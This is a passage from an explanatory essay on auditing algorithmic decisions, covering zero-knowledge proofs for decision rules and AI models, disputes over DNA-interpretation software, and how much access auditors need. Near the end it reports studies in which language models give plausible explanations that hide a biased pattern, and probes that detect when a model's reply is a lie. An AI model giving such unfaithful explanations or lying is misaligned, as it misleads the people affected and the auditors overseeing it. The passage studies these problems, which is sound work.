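|---|---|---|---|
| Points the rule adds: 3 | 5 | 2^3 × 3^5 = 1,944 | 12 |
| Points before: 4 | 2 | 2^4 × 3^2 = 144 | 6 |
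| Points after: 7 | 7 | 2^7 × 3^7 = 279,936 | 3 |

Anyone can multiply the first two published numbers. The result, 72, leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23, which matches the third number. The secret points therefore add up, although nobody outside the office has seen them. (The office made this work by using the sum of the first two keys, 5 + 2, as the third key.)

Nobody can work out the number of points from the published 12 alone, because every number from 0 to 10 has a key that gives 12. For example, 0 points with a key of 4 also gives 12. In the toy version, the office could use that second key to cheat. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find a second key.

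The toy arithmetic also starts again at 0 after 10, so a dishonest office could pass off 8 + 5 points as 2. A real proof must also show that every number stays within its limits.

### Rule, input and decision

Kroll and colleagues apply such proofs to whole decisions. For each claim, the office publishes three commitments:

- A, to the decision rule
- B, to the input data for this claim
- C, to the decision

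The office then proves the statement "the rule in A, applied to the data in B, gives the decision in C". If the office gives the claimant the keys to B and C, she can check that B contains her own rent and income and that C is the decision she received. The rule stays secret, but she can see that A is the same for every claim and that the office published it in January.

A rule that applies to everyone can still single people out. The exception for claim number 4471902 would be part of the rule in A, so the proof would still be valid. Kroll and colleagues note that extra weight for a certain postal code, gender and birth month could be enough to target one person. Committing to the rule early stops the office from tailoring it to claims it hasn't seen, but not from targeting people it already knows. A regulator could therefore also demand proof that the rule has particular properties. For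 instance, the program could score each claim a second time with the nationality changed, and the office could prove that both scores were equal.

### The visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues apply their proposal to the American diversity visa lottery, in which the State Department offers 50,000 permanent resident visas a year to people from underrepresented countries. As they describe it, the department groups applicants by country of birth and puts each group in random order. It then uses a formula to decide how many people to take from the top of each list, and screens the winners.

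In May 2011, the department had to withdraw the results of the draw for 2012. Because of a programming error, about 90 percent of the roughly 22,000 winners were people who had applied in the first two days of a month-long registration period. The department held a new draw in July.

That error left an obvious pattern, but an official who rigged the draw for a few friends would leave none. Some applicants suspect the department of favouring people who have helped the American government. According to Kroll and colleagues, this suspicion may expose winners to reprisals, so they need a way to convince others that they won by chance.

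If the department had published its code, someone might have spotted the 2011 error. But the code couldn't have shown that any draw was honest. The program takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so every run produces different winners and nobody can reproduce the official result. An official whose friend has a 1 in 100 chance of winning could rerun the program until the friend wins, which would take about 100 runs on average, and then announce that result.

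Publishing the applications as well would violate the applicants' privacy. The department could publish numbers instead of names, but then an official could assign a winning number to a friend after the draw.

Insiders have rigged other draws. An employee of an association that runs lotteries for several American states installed software on the computer that drew the numbers and used what it revealed to buy winning tickets. He received a ten-year prison sentence in 2015.

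### A draw that outsiders can check

In the redesigned lottery, the program derives all its random choices from one recorded seed, which makes the draw repeatable. But whoever controls the seed controls the result, so Kroll and colleagues recommend combining random numbers from several sources.

Suppose the seed is a single digit. The department picks 4 in secret and publishes a commitment to it before anyone applies. After registration closes, a non-profit contributes 7, and a ball drawn at a public ceremony shows 5. The department then opens its commitment. The three numbers add up to 16, and the last digit, 6, becomes the seed. If the draw is fair, every seed is equally likely, whatever the other two picked. Without the commitment, the department could have waited to see the 7 and the 5 and then chosen the digit that produced the seed it wanted.

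An official who knows the seed could help a friend by changing the order in which the program reads the files. To prevent this, the program should combine the seed with something that identifies each application, such as a hash of its contents. It can then rank applicants by the resulting numbers.

In order, the steps would look roughly like this:

| When | What the department publishes | What this prevents |
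|---|---|---|
| Before registration | Commitments to the program and to its own random number | Adapting either of them to the applications |
| After registration closes | A commitment to every application | Adding or altering entries once the seed is known |
| At the ceremony | The other random numbers | Choosing the seed |
| With the results | A proof that the committed program, applied to the committed applications and the seed, gives the announced winners | Using another program, or repeating the draw until a favourite wins |

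An applicant with the opening key to her own application can check that the published list includes it unchanged. She, or an organisation she trusts, can also check that the seed matches the numbers from the ceremony and that the proof is valid. None of these checks requires the source code or other people's applications, but they don't show whether the program follows the law that governs the lottery. Kroll and colleagues leave that question to an oversight body, which can read the code and confirm that it matches the commitment.

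### Invented entries

Kroll and colleagues concede in a footnote that the department could slip in "shills", entries that belong to nobody. If one of them won, officials could give its place to anyone they liked.

Suppose a country has 100,000 real applicants and 1,000 places. If the department adds 1,000 invented entries before it publishes the commitments, about 10 of them will win. The proof will still be valid, because the committed program did pick those winners from the committed entries.

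Kroll and colleagues say this is hard to prevent by technical means, though research on secure electronic voting offers methods. An ordinary audit could also help. If an auditor picked 300 of the 101,000 entries at random and tried to contact the people behind them, she would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one invented entry.

### Turning a model into equations

The same approach works for machine-learning models, with the weights as part of the committed rule. But the proof then has to cover every calculation the model makes, which can mean billions of steps.

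*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes one common method. The prover writes the inputs, weights and intermediate results into a large grid of whole numbers. It then proves that certain cells are equal, that others contain only values from a fixed table, and that the numbers in each row satisfy certain equations.

Take a unit that calculates h = max(0, rent − income). With a rent of €900 and an income of €850, the difference d is 50. The proof has to establish two facts:

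- h × (h − d) = 0, so h is either 0 or 50.
- Neither h nor h − d is negative, which rules out 0.

Division is harder because the grid has no fractions. To prove that 17 divided by 5, rounded to the nearest whole number, is 3, the prover shows that 2 × 17 + 5 = 2 × 5 × 3 + 9 and that the remainder, 9, is smaller than 2 × 5. Always rounding down is simpler, but it reduced the accuracy of three image classifiers by about 10 to 11 percentage points.

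A checker who read the whole grid would see the secret weights and have a lot of work to do, so the prover encodes the grid as polynomials and commits to them. If any row breaks an equation, a polynomial that should be zero for every row is nonzero for that one. The checker can detect this by testing related polynomials at one random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than a million points, so with 10^76 points to choose from, the chance of missing the error is at most 1 in 10^70. A hash of the prover's commitments can determine the point, so that the prover can't choose one that hides the error.

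### What ZKAudit proved

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built a system called ZKAudit. The developer first publishes commitments to the training data and the finished weights, with a proof that training on this data produced these weights. Later, someone can propose a calculation on the data and the model, and the developer publishes the result with a proof that it is correct.

Proving one training step on one picture took 47.5 to 328 seconds for a small image classifier, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. The provable training method lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on three sets of pictures.

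The researchers then estimated what different audits would cost in computing time:

| Question | Data | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| How high does the system rank a given item, to within 5 percentage points? | Film ratings | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 percentage point | Film ratings | $10.59 |
| How would recommendations change with different inputs or settings? | Film ratings | $8,456 |
| Do the training data contain anything similar to a copyright holder's picture? | Flower pictures | $108 |
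| What are the demographics of the items in the data? | Flower pictures | $108 |

The third question required so much computation because the developer had to prove the training twice. The last row shows only how much computation would be needed, since the flower data contain no demographic information. The system also revealed the model's architecture, though not its weights.

### Proofs for large language models

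Language models can be thousands of times larger than that image classifier. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, describes a system that took about 22 seconds to prove an output of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters.

Two systems from November 2026 handle much larger models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes one and compares it with FlashProve, the system behind Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026).

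| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | About 32 billion parameters | 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion |
| Longest text tested | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Speed on one chip | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 44 a second | About 111 tokens a second, in batches of 24 texts |
| Time compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | 70 to 95 times |
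| Size of a proof | 106 to 477 MiB | About 18.8 MB |
| Does it hide the weights? | No | Yes |

The overhead of 70 to 95 times comes from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The speeds are hard to compare directly because the systems ran on different chips and prove different things. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, including the random choices and the point where the reply ends. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely one to follow a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. Under that setting, a provider could cut a reply short without failing the check.

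Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so an outsider could recover a model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. Solberg therefore recommends them for models whose weights are already public.

Both systems also replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's tests on a 32-billion-parameter model, the most likely next token differed between the two versions at 13.7 percent of positions. The whole-number version scored 81.8 percent on a broad knowledge test, compared with 83.2 percent for the original. A benefits office that wanted such proofs would therefore have to score real claims with the whole-number version, and an auditor would have to repeat on that version any tests already run on the original.

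The software that checks the proofs can also have faults. Computer-checked proofs cover FlashProve's protocol, but the developers have only tested the programs that implement it.

Proofs about how a developer trained a language model are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, plus about two minutes per billion parameters to commit to the weights. But these times are for a challenge of 512 tokens, a tiny part of the text such models train on.

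### Proofs of fairness

An operator can also prove facts about how its model treats groups. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Confidential-PROFITT, a system for decision trees, the type of model that Rotterdam used. With this system, a developer can prove that it trained a tree under a fairness constraint while keeping the tree and the training data secret.

A tree that treats groups equally in the training data may not do so in use. The gap in the hiring tool's decisions depended on whose applications the auditor used, and an operator could have produced a valid proof for each result. Godinot and colleagues describe a 2025 system by Franzese and colleagues that addresses this by proving fairness on the data a model receives in use. For the benefits office, such a proof would cover the people who filed claims.

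### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose the benefits office publishes a valid proof with every decision. If the tax authority confuses a claimant with someone else, the office will apply the rule correctly to the wrong income, and the proof will still be valid. The tax authority could sign its figures, and the office could prove that it used a signed figure, but this would show only where the figure came from.

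The proof also doesn't show whether the rule is legal. A judge can decide that after ordering the office to open A. The commitment prevents the office from handing over a more innocent rule than the one it used.

For learned rules, ZKAudit can prove that a model was trained on a particular set of past cases, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no protection if someone manipulated those cases beforehand. The cases might also be genuine but unrepresentative, for instance if investigators had mostly visited foreign claimants.

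Finally, the office can act without the program. A clerk might send an investigator to a claimant whose committed decision was "pay". If the law made a referral invalid without a proof, the claimant could object when no proof arrived. But the clerk could still informally tell an investigator to look into her.

### Whether to build systems this way

The strongest reason to build such proofs into a system is that they let an operator answer to the public without giving up a legitimate secret. Goyal and colleagues point out that companies resist giving auditors access to their models partly to protect trade secrets. That excuse is weaker if a company can prove what the auditor wants to know without revealing the model.

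Cost is a serious objection for some uses and a weak one for others. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. If the benefits office had a language model read one letter of that length with each of its 50,000 claims, the proofs would cost about $3,200 a year. They would take up about 7 terabytes, and one processor core could check them all in 11 days. The office would need a different system if the model's weights were secret. A chat service that answers millions of people a day could hardly afford to multiply its computing by 40 or more.

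Such a service could prove that a random sample of its answers followed the rule. Or it could use remote attestation, which takes much less computation than proofs but requires trust in the chip. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) likewise recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, and sampling for systems that make decisions in rapid succession.

All these methods need the operator's help. Godinot and colleagues list this and the heavy computation as drawbacks of zero-knowledge proofs, although their own method of retrieving audit answers privately also needs the operator to take part. An outsider can't produce a proof about weights she has never seen, so a law or a large customer may have to require the operator to provide one.

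Proofs usually come too late for decisions already made. Kroll and colleagues write that their methods "cannot salvage a poorly designed system after the fact". If the office never committed to last year's rule and kept no reliable record of its inputs, it can't now prove which rule it applied.

An operator can start making commitments for future decisions without waiting for a new system. The benefits office could publish a commitment to its present program tomorrow, at almost no cost, and a new one with each update. Claimants couldn't yet verify their own decisions, but a court that later ordered the office to disclose the program could check whether the file it received matched the commitment.

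## Accuracy, reasons and effects

Suppose the benefits office gives an auditor everything she asks for: the program, its settings, the logs, and a proof that the same rule scored every claim. She still can't tell whether a flagged claimant was cheating, why the office chose its list of risk areas, or whether the investigations do more good than harm.

An auditor can face three obstacles, and disclosure removes only the first. The first is missing access, where the evidence exists but the operator hasn't handed it over. The second is missing ground truth, where nobody has the correct answer against which to score an output. The third is disagreement about values, where people accept the same facts but want different things.

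### A number for DNA evidence

Courts lack ground truth when software interprets DNA. Laboratories can now obtain a DNA profile from a few skin cells, so they often detect DNA from several people in a sample from a gun. A profile lists the variants, called alleles, that a person has at certain places in the genome. In a mixture, the analyst can't be sure which alleles belong to the same person. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for the American standards institute NIST, compares the problem to fingerprints left on top of one another. The test also misses some alleles and picks up stray ones.

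Probabilistic genotyping software weighs the possible combinations and reports a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(E | Hp) / P(E | Hd)

E is the test data. Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis, for instance that the defendant and one unknown person left the DNA. Hd is the defence's hypothesis, for instance that two unknown people left it. A ratio above 1 supports the prosecution's hypothesis, and one below 1 supports the defence's. The software calculates a ratio for each locus and multiplies the ratios together, so three loci with ratios of 10, 6 and 5 give 300.

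People often misread the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA data are if a suspect contributed to the sample with how probable they are if he did not. In a federal case against Kevin Johnson, New York City's software reported ratios of 156 for one gun and 66 million for another. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* misstated the first ratio by describing the gun's DNA as "156 times more likely than not" to include Johnson's. Suppose that before the test, Johnson and 9,999 other people were equally likely to have left the DNA. A ratio of 156 would raise his probability from 0.01 percent to 156 / (156 + 9,999), or about 1.5 percent. A ratio of 66 million would raise it above 99.9 percent.

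### Why casework has no answer key

In a real case, nobody knows whether the defendant's DNA is in the sample, so the software's result cannot be checked against a known answer. A laboratory can instead test the software on mixtures of DNA from known people and check whether it correctly indicates whose DNA is present.

But even then the laboratory has no correct likelihood ratio to check its result against. The ratio depends on the statistical model, the analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to the sample, and the threshold below which the laboratory ignores a faint signal. Butler and colleagues conclude that "there is no single, true likelihood ratio" for any sample.

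A laboratory can still check whether a program's ratios are too high overall. By definition, a result with a ratio of 1,000 or more is at least 1,000 times as probable if the person contributed as if he didn't. The probability that a contributor gets such a result can't be more than 1, so the probability that a non-contributor gets one can't be more than 1 in 1,000. If 50 out of 10,000 non-contributors get a ratio above 1,000, the program is probably overstating the evidence.

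Passing this check on easy samples is weak evidence that a program will pass it on hard ones. Butler and colleagues consider it inappropriate to apply a program's overall reliability to a specific case. They want results from known samples similar in complexity to the one in the case, with as many contributors and as little DNA.

Two respected programs can disagree widely about a difficult DNA sample. William Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, described a federal case in which the program STRmix calculated that the DNA evidence was 24 times more probable if the defendant had not contributed to the sample than if he had. Its competitor TrueAllele calculated a figure of 1.2 million to 16.7 million, depending on the reference population, also in favour of the defendant not having contributed.

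Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2023) replied in a commentary on Thompson's article. (Perlin's company, Cybergenetics, makes TrueAllele.) They pointed out that both programs favoured the defendant, and attributed the difference between their results to the input. TrueAllele had used 210 peaks and STRmix only 24, because the laboratory's threshold removed the rest. When they lowered the threshold, STRmix's factor rose to 4.8 million.

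This explains the gap well, but it also shows how much the result depends on the threshold. At various thresholds, the likelihood ratio from STRmix ranged from 3.35 to 30.5 million. The highest value came from 38 peaks, while 54 peaks gave 4.8 million, so more data didn't always strengthen the result. An analyst can't choose the threshold by checking which one gives the correct ratio, because nobody knows the correct ratio.

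Butler and colleagues also describe a 2024 comparison of the two programs on laboratory-made mixtures. In 26 percent of 152 comparisons, the ratios differed by a factor of 10,000 or more. Most of these differences would not have changed the conclusion, and the researchers counted only 9 percent of all comparisons as different in a way that mattered. But for one four-person mixture, TrueAllele favoured exclusion and STRmix favoured inclusion, each by a factor of more than a million, so at least one of them was badly wrong.

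### An undisclosed function in New York

The software in the Johnson case was the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed in 2010. The office used it in about 1,350 cases from 2011 until around the start of 2017. For years the office refused to show defence experts the code, even under an order requiring them to keep it confidential. Judge Valerie Caproni was the first judge to make the office disclose it. She ruled in July 2016 that the code was relevant, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*.

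The defence's experts found a function that the office had not disclosed, called CheckFrequencyForRemoval. It works like this:

1. It lists the alleles that the test found at a locus.
2. It adds up how common these alleles are in each of four population groups.
3. If the total reaches 97 percent in any group, the program leaves that locus out of the calculation.

When a sample contains nearly every allele that people have at a locus, almost anyone would fit. But a defendant with one of the rare missing alleles fits badly, and that locus may be the best evidence in his favor. Suppose four loci have likelihood ratios of 10, 6, 5 and 0.01. Their product is 3, which is weak evidence against him, but leaving out the fourth locus raises it to 300.

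The office had changed the program soon after first using it, because of a mathematical problem that could skew results. It ran a "performance check" on the new version but did not fully validate it, and it didn't inform the state commission that had approved FST. Eugene Lien, a senior official at the laboratory, later argued that the change had not affected the program's methodology.

Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019), tested this by running FST with the function on and off. They used the 439 mixtures from the office's own validation study, and the function removed data from 104 of them, or 23.7 percent. They then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them:

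| Result for a non-contributor | Function off | Function on |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio below 1 (correct) | 27,976 | 27,977 |
| Ratio of exactly 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 to 10, "limited" support for inclusion | 18 | 14 |
| 10 to 100, "moderate" | 4 | 7 |
| Above 100, "strong" or "very strong" | 1 | 2 |

Matthews and colleagues conclude that the function skewed results towards false inclusion. Their counts only partly support this. There were 23 false inclusions with or without the function, because five results began to implicate an innocent person and five stopped doing so. But the false inclusions were stronger with the function, and nine rather than five had ratios above 10. These numbers are small, but one such result could be decisive for a defendant.

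The dispute over FST involved all three obstacles. The court order provided the missing access and exposed the function. Researchers needed mixtures with known contributors to find out how often the function led to errors. Since October 2017, when Caproni made the code public at ProPublica's request, anyone with the data from an old case has been able to rerun it without the function. This would show whether the ratio changes, but not whether the mixture contained the defendant's DNA. People who accept the 23.7 percent figure can still disagree about whether an oversight body should have to approve such a change, and the office continued to defend FST.

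### Audits that meet the standard

American laboratories must test DNA software themselves before using it in cases. These tests are not external audits, because the laboratories run the software, but judges rely on them. Courts have excluded results when a sample was more complex than those the laboratory had tested. Outside auditors also inspect the laboratories, but Butler and colleagues note that these auditors check only whether the laboratory has done the required kinds of study, not how well the software performed.

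A 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets requirements for the laboratories' own tests. In April 2026, Jin and colleagues compared it with the five reports they could find in a public repository, which run to more than 280 pages. The reports come from laboratories in New York City (two reports), Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland, and all concern STRmix. Jin and colleagues read the standard as leniently as they could and found that all five could count as compliant. They then worked out what the standard was trying to achieve, and found that the reports fell short:

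| Aim of the standard | What the reports contain |
|---|---|
| Test the software together with the analyst who uses it | Two laboratories gave the software the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case has to estimate |
| Fix in advance what counts as acceptable | Vague expectations, such as that ratios for true contributors "should be high" |
| Measure accuracy on one-person samples and simple two-person mixtures | Accuracy tests on one-person samples only |
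| Set limits on use where the software fails | No limits by type of sample in any report |

The analyst's estimate of the number of contributors matters a great deal. In one New York report, analysts underestimated it in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and several false exclusions followed. Maryland's report gave false inclusion rates of up to 1.3 percent and false exclusion rates of up to 16 percent, and described them as expected. New York's reports attributed some errors to difficult samples and concluded that trained analysts would notice others, but the laboratory had not tested this.

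Two of the reports carry the copyright of ESR, which develops STRmix, and according to a memo in Colorado's report, ESR submitted the results. ESR may therefore have done part of the testing that the laboratory was supposed to do.

Five reports are a small sample when 91 American laboratories use STRmix, and three of the five predate the standard. Two members of the team, Nathaniel Adams and Dan Krane, often testify as experts in cases involving this kind of software. Both worked on the FST study, and Adams had reviewed FST's code for Johnson's defence. Their experience helps explain why they looked for these gaps, but readers can check the quotations against the public reports.

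### The developers' case

The developers answer that they have tested their programs extensively. STRmix's *Published in FSI* describes a study of 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories. The study concentrated on mixtures of three to six people because a panel of presidential advisers had asked for more evidence about them. Perlin and colleagues cite eight peer-reviewed validation studies of TrueAllele, on mixtures of up to ten people. Tests on mixtures from known people are real evidence because researchers can check the results against the truth. But at least one of the eight TrueAllele studies used evidence from 72 criminal cases, where nobody knows for certain whose DNA was in the mixtures. Tests on known mixtures are most useful to a court if it can find tested samples similar to the one in its case. Butler and colleagues found that published studies often lack the detail needed for this,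 though they also call probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for interpreting mixtures.

A press release, Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Reliability Upheld in Over 50 Admissibility Challenges* (2026), cites court rulings instead. These are weaker evidence, because a judge who admits a result decides that a jury may hear it without determining how often the software is wrong. According to ProPublica, almost all judges had also admitted results from FST, and until 2016 none of them could have known about the function that removed data.

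### What a program computes and why its makers chose it

The code of CheckFrequencyForRemoval shows exactly when FST drops a locus, but not why the office wanted this. A programmer who meant to hurt defendants could have written the same lines as one who was rushing to fix a bug. Matthews and colleagues found no sign of a deliberate attempt to harm the defence, and blamed "sloppy fixes". They relied partly on Lien's account and on documents from litigation and freedom of information requests.

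Kroll and colleagues ask how anyone could "judge the intent of a piece of software". Software has no intentions, so an auditor has to look for those of the people who commissioned, wrote and approved it. Kroll and colleagues suggest that operators declare a system's purpose before using it, so that others can check the system against the declaration. This would make it harder to invent a respectable purpose after a complaint, but an operator could still declare a false one.

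Even if nobody chose the rule that a learned model applies, somebody chose which past cases it would learn from, which fields it could read and what it should predict. Kroll and colleagues add that using a model nobody can interpret is itself a design decision. An auditor can ask for the reasons behind all these choices.

### "The program does not use race"

Suppose the benefits office makes this claim. Its program has no field for race, but it adds 15 points to claims from certain postcodes. Of 10,000 claimants, 4,000 live in these risk areas:

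| | Minority claimants | Majority claimants |
|---|---|---|
| In risk areas | 2,800 | 1,200 |
| Elsewhere | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| Share who get the 15 points | 70% | 20% |

Whether the claim is true depends on what the office means by it:

- **The program never reads a claimant's race.** This is true, and an auditor can confirm it from the code and the list of inputs.
- **The points fall equally on all races.** This is false. Minority claimants get 10.5 points on average from the postcode rule, and majority claimants get 3.
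- **The office did not choose the postcodes because of race.** Neither the code nor the scores can settle this.

An analyst may have listed these postcodes because they had the most confirmed fraud, or an official may have listed them to investigate minorities without saying so. Somebody may also have copied an old list without asking where it came from. In each case, the program and its hash would be identical, and a given claimant would get the same score.

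The auditor can compare the list with the fraud figures. If the list omits high-fraud areas that are mostly white and includes low-fraud minority areas, the innocent explanation becomes less likely. But the fraud figures may be biased, because an office that has mostly investigated minority areas will have found most of its fraud there.

Better evidence would come from emails, minutes and earlier drafts. They might show, for example, that the office tested and rejected a list that caught as much fraud with a smaller gap between the groups. A court can order the disclosure of these documents, but it cannot recover reasons that nobody wrote down or remembers.

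Even an honest motive may not settle whether the rule is acceptable. Some people think an office may use any fact that predicts fraud. Others think it shouldn't treat people as suspects because of their neighbours.

### Explanations written after the decision

Many systems generate a reason for each decision, and that reason can be true but misleading. For example, the logged claim scored 85 points, including 20 because the rent exceeded the income and 15 for the postcode. The office writes to the claimant that it referred her case "because your rent exceeds your income". It would have paid without those 20 points, but it would also have paid without the 15 for her postcode, which would have left her score at 70. By mentioning only the rent, which she will probably accept as a reason, the letter leaves out the postcode, which she might have challenged.

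Developers often explain a learned model's decisions with a separate tool that alters the details of a case slightly, measures how the score changes and reports which details mattered most. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can fool two popular tools of this kind, LIME and SHAP. Their model scored real defendants by race alone. It detected the artificial cases that the tools generated and scored them by irrelevant details, so the tools often reported that those details mattered most.

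A language model can write an explanation of its decision, but the explanation is another output, not a record of how the model reached the decision. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their explanations gave plausible arguments for A and almost never mentioned the pattern, although nobody had programmed the models to hide it.

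Auditors can test a model's explanation of its decision. If the model labels a claim suspicious "because the rent is unusually high", the auditor can lower the rent, leave everything else unchanged and rerun the model several times. If the label stays, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. If it disappears, the rent did matter, but something else may have mattered as well. The auditor could repeat the test with the claimant's name or postcode, which the explanation did not mention.

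### The same scores, different damage

An accurate output can still do harm if people use it to answer the wrong question. A likelihood ratio concerns whose DNA is in a sample, not how it got there. Butler and colleagues point out that people constantly shed DNA and can carry someone else's from one surface to another. A juror who takes a high ratio for DNA on a gun as proof that the defendant held it may convict an innocent person, even if the ratio is accurate.

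In the benefits office, the damage depends largely on what the office does after the program flags a claim. About 2,000 of the 5,000 claims that go to investigators each year turn out to be in order. Suppose each investigation takes two months and each of these 2,000 people receives €900 a month. If the office keeps paying during the investigation, they have to find their bank statements and perhaps put up with a visit. If it freezes payments, it temporarily withholds €3.6 million from people who are entitled to it, and some will fall behind on their rent. The program and its scores are the same in both cases, so an audit confined to the program would give the same result.

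The clerks' workload also affects how many mistaken referrals go through. They may stop many of them if they have time to read each file, but will probably stop very few if they have to confirm 200 referrals a day.

### What field experiments can measure

In a field experiment, researchers change how a system is used for a randomly chosen group of real people and compare their outcomes with everyone else's. Kosuke Imai and colleagues studied one in Dane County, Wisconsin, where chance determined whether a judge saw a program's risk assessment of a defendant before deciding on release. Across about 1,900 cases, seeing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, which testing the program alone could not have shown.

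If the benefits office already freezes payments, it could keep paying a random 1,000 of the people it flags and freeze the payments of another random 1,000. Suppose that after six months 18 percent of those with frozen payments are behind on their rent, compared with 10 percent of the others. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Because the groups were chosen at random, the freeze very likely caused the difference.

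An experiment can also provide missing data on which claims are false. The office never learns how many of the 45,000 claims it pays without checks are false. If it investigated a random 450 of them and found 9 false claims, or 2 percent, it could estimate that about 900 false claims a year get through, with a plausible range of roughly 400 to 1,700. Without this figure, nobody can say what share of all false claims the program catches. The estimate still relies on the investigators judging the claims correctly.

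Such results apply only to one office at one time. The comparison also does not measure effects on people in neither group. For example, rumours of frozen payments may discourage some people from making false claims and others from claiming money they are owed.

Suppose the office also finds that freezing payments saves it €150 per flagged claim, or €750,000 a year. If the 8-point difference holds for all 5,000 flagged claimants, the policy puts about 400 more people behind on their rent each year. A finance minister and a tenants' group could accept both figures and still disagree about whether to continue the policy. The office would not narrow their disagreement by publishing its code, its case files and the full results of the experiment.

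## How much access an auditor needs

An operator can decide how much of its system to let an auditor examine. Auditors usually ask for more access than operators want to give, and researchers have disagreed about how much auditors need.

### Two positions from 2024

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who can only send inputs has to guess which ones will expose a fault, and can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to forge a payslip, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the question. If only the filter blocked it, anyone who gets past the filter may get the answer.

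With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would most affect the output, instead of searching by trial and error. She can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to find out whether it has harmful abilities it doesn't normally show. Outside-the-box access lets her trace a fault to the training data or to a decision by the developers.

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should get at least black-box access, which lets them test a system without seeing its code or training data. They say the results describe what the system does, so the operator can't dismiss them as a misreading of its code. The same test works on different systems, and still works after an operator rebuilds one. The auditor can run it before launch, on cases that have not yet arisen, and repeat it cheaply. Cen and Alur concede that such tests can't show what the developers intended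 or whether they followed good practice. But they think full access is often unnecessary, because an auditor who examines many systems can't tailor the procedure to each one.

These positions are compatible, since a necessary minimum may still be insufficient. They differ mainly on what more to demand. Casper and colleagues want more access whenever an audit needs more scrutiny, while Cen and Alur would first decide what the audit has to show and then what evidence that requires. Cen and Alur's approach works well for the benefits office. The auditor only needs to submit claims to find out whether nationality changes scores on a sample of them. To find out why the office chose its risk areas, she needs emails and minutes, and the model weights would not help her.

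Companies have also used the case for black-box testing to argue against disclosure. While lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues, who cite this statement, call it unsubstantiated. It is plausible for average performance but wrong for hidden exceptions, such as the rule that sets a single claim's score to zero.

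### Measuring what access adds

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues, including Cen, measured how much access helps an auditor compared with the number of queries and computing power. The auditor in their experiments was a probe, a small neural network trained to answer one audit question. They measured computing power by the probe's size.

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the audited model's final answer. At the next level, it also received the raw score or probabilities behind that answer. Further levels added the numbers from the hidden layers, which lie between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output.

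The procedure was the same for every question:

1. The researchers chose a question to which they already knew the answer, such as the size of a model's demographic parity gap.
2. They fixed a level of access, a number of queries and a probe size.
3. They trained a probe within these limits and tested it on examples it had not met in training.
4. They did this 64 times for each combination of limits, with different random choices.
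5. They looked for combinations that gave equally good audits. If little access with many queries works as well as more access with few queries, an auditor can trade one for the other.

They applied it to three tasks:

| | Fairness gap | Altered answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the probe | How large is the gap between two groups? | Did the operator report the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
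| Audited models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and probe size | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

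For the fairness gap, a larger probe reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, and more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points once the probe was reasonably large. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the necessary information. An auditor of the hiring tool would likewise gain more from testing more applications than from seeing the tool's internals.

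In the altered-answers case, the dishonest operator replaced the model's answer with its answer to a similar input that got the opposite decision. The researchers measured the probability that each probe would rate a random altered answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With only the yes/no answers, this probability stayed at about 0.5 however many queries the auditor made and however large the probe was. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Even with all of this access, the probability averaged only about 0.69 across all query numbers and probe sizes.

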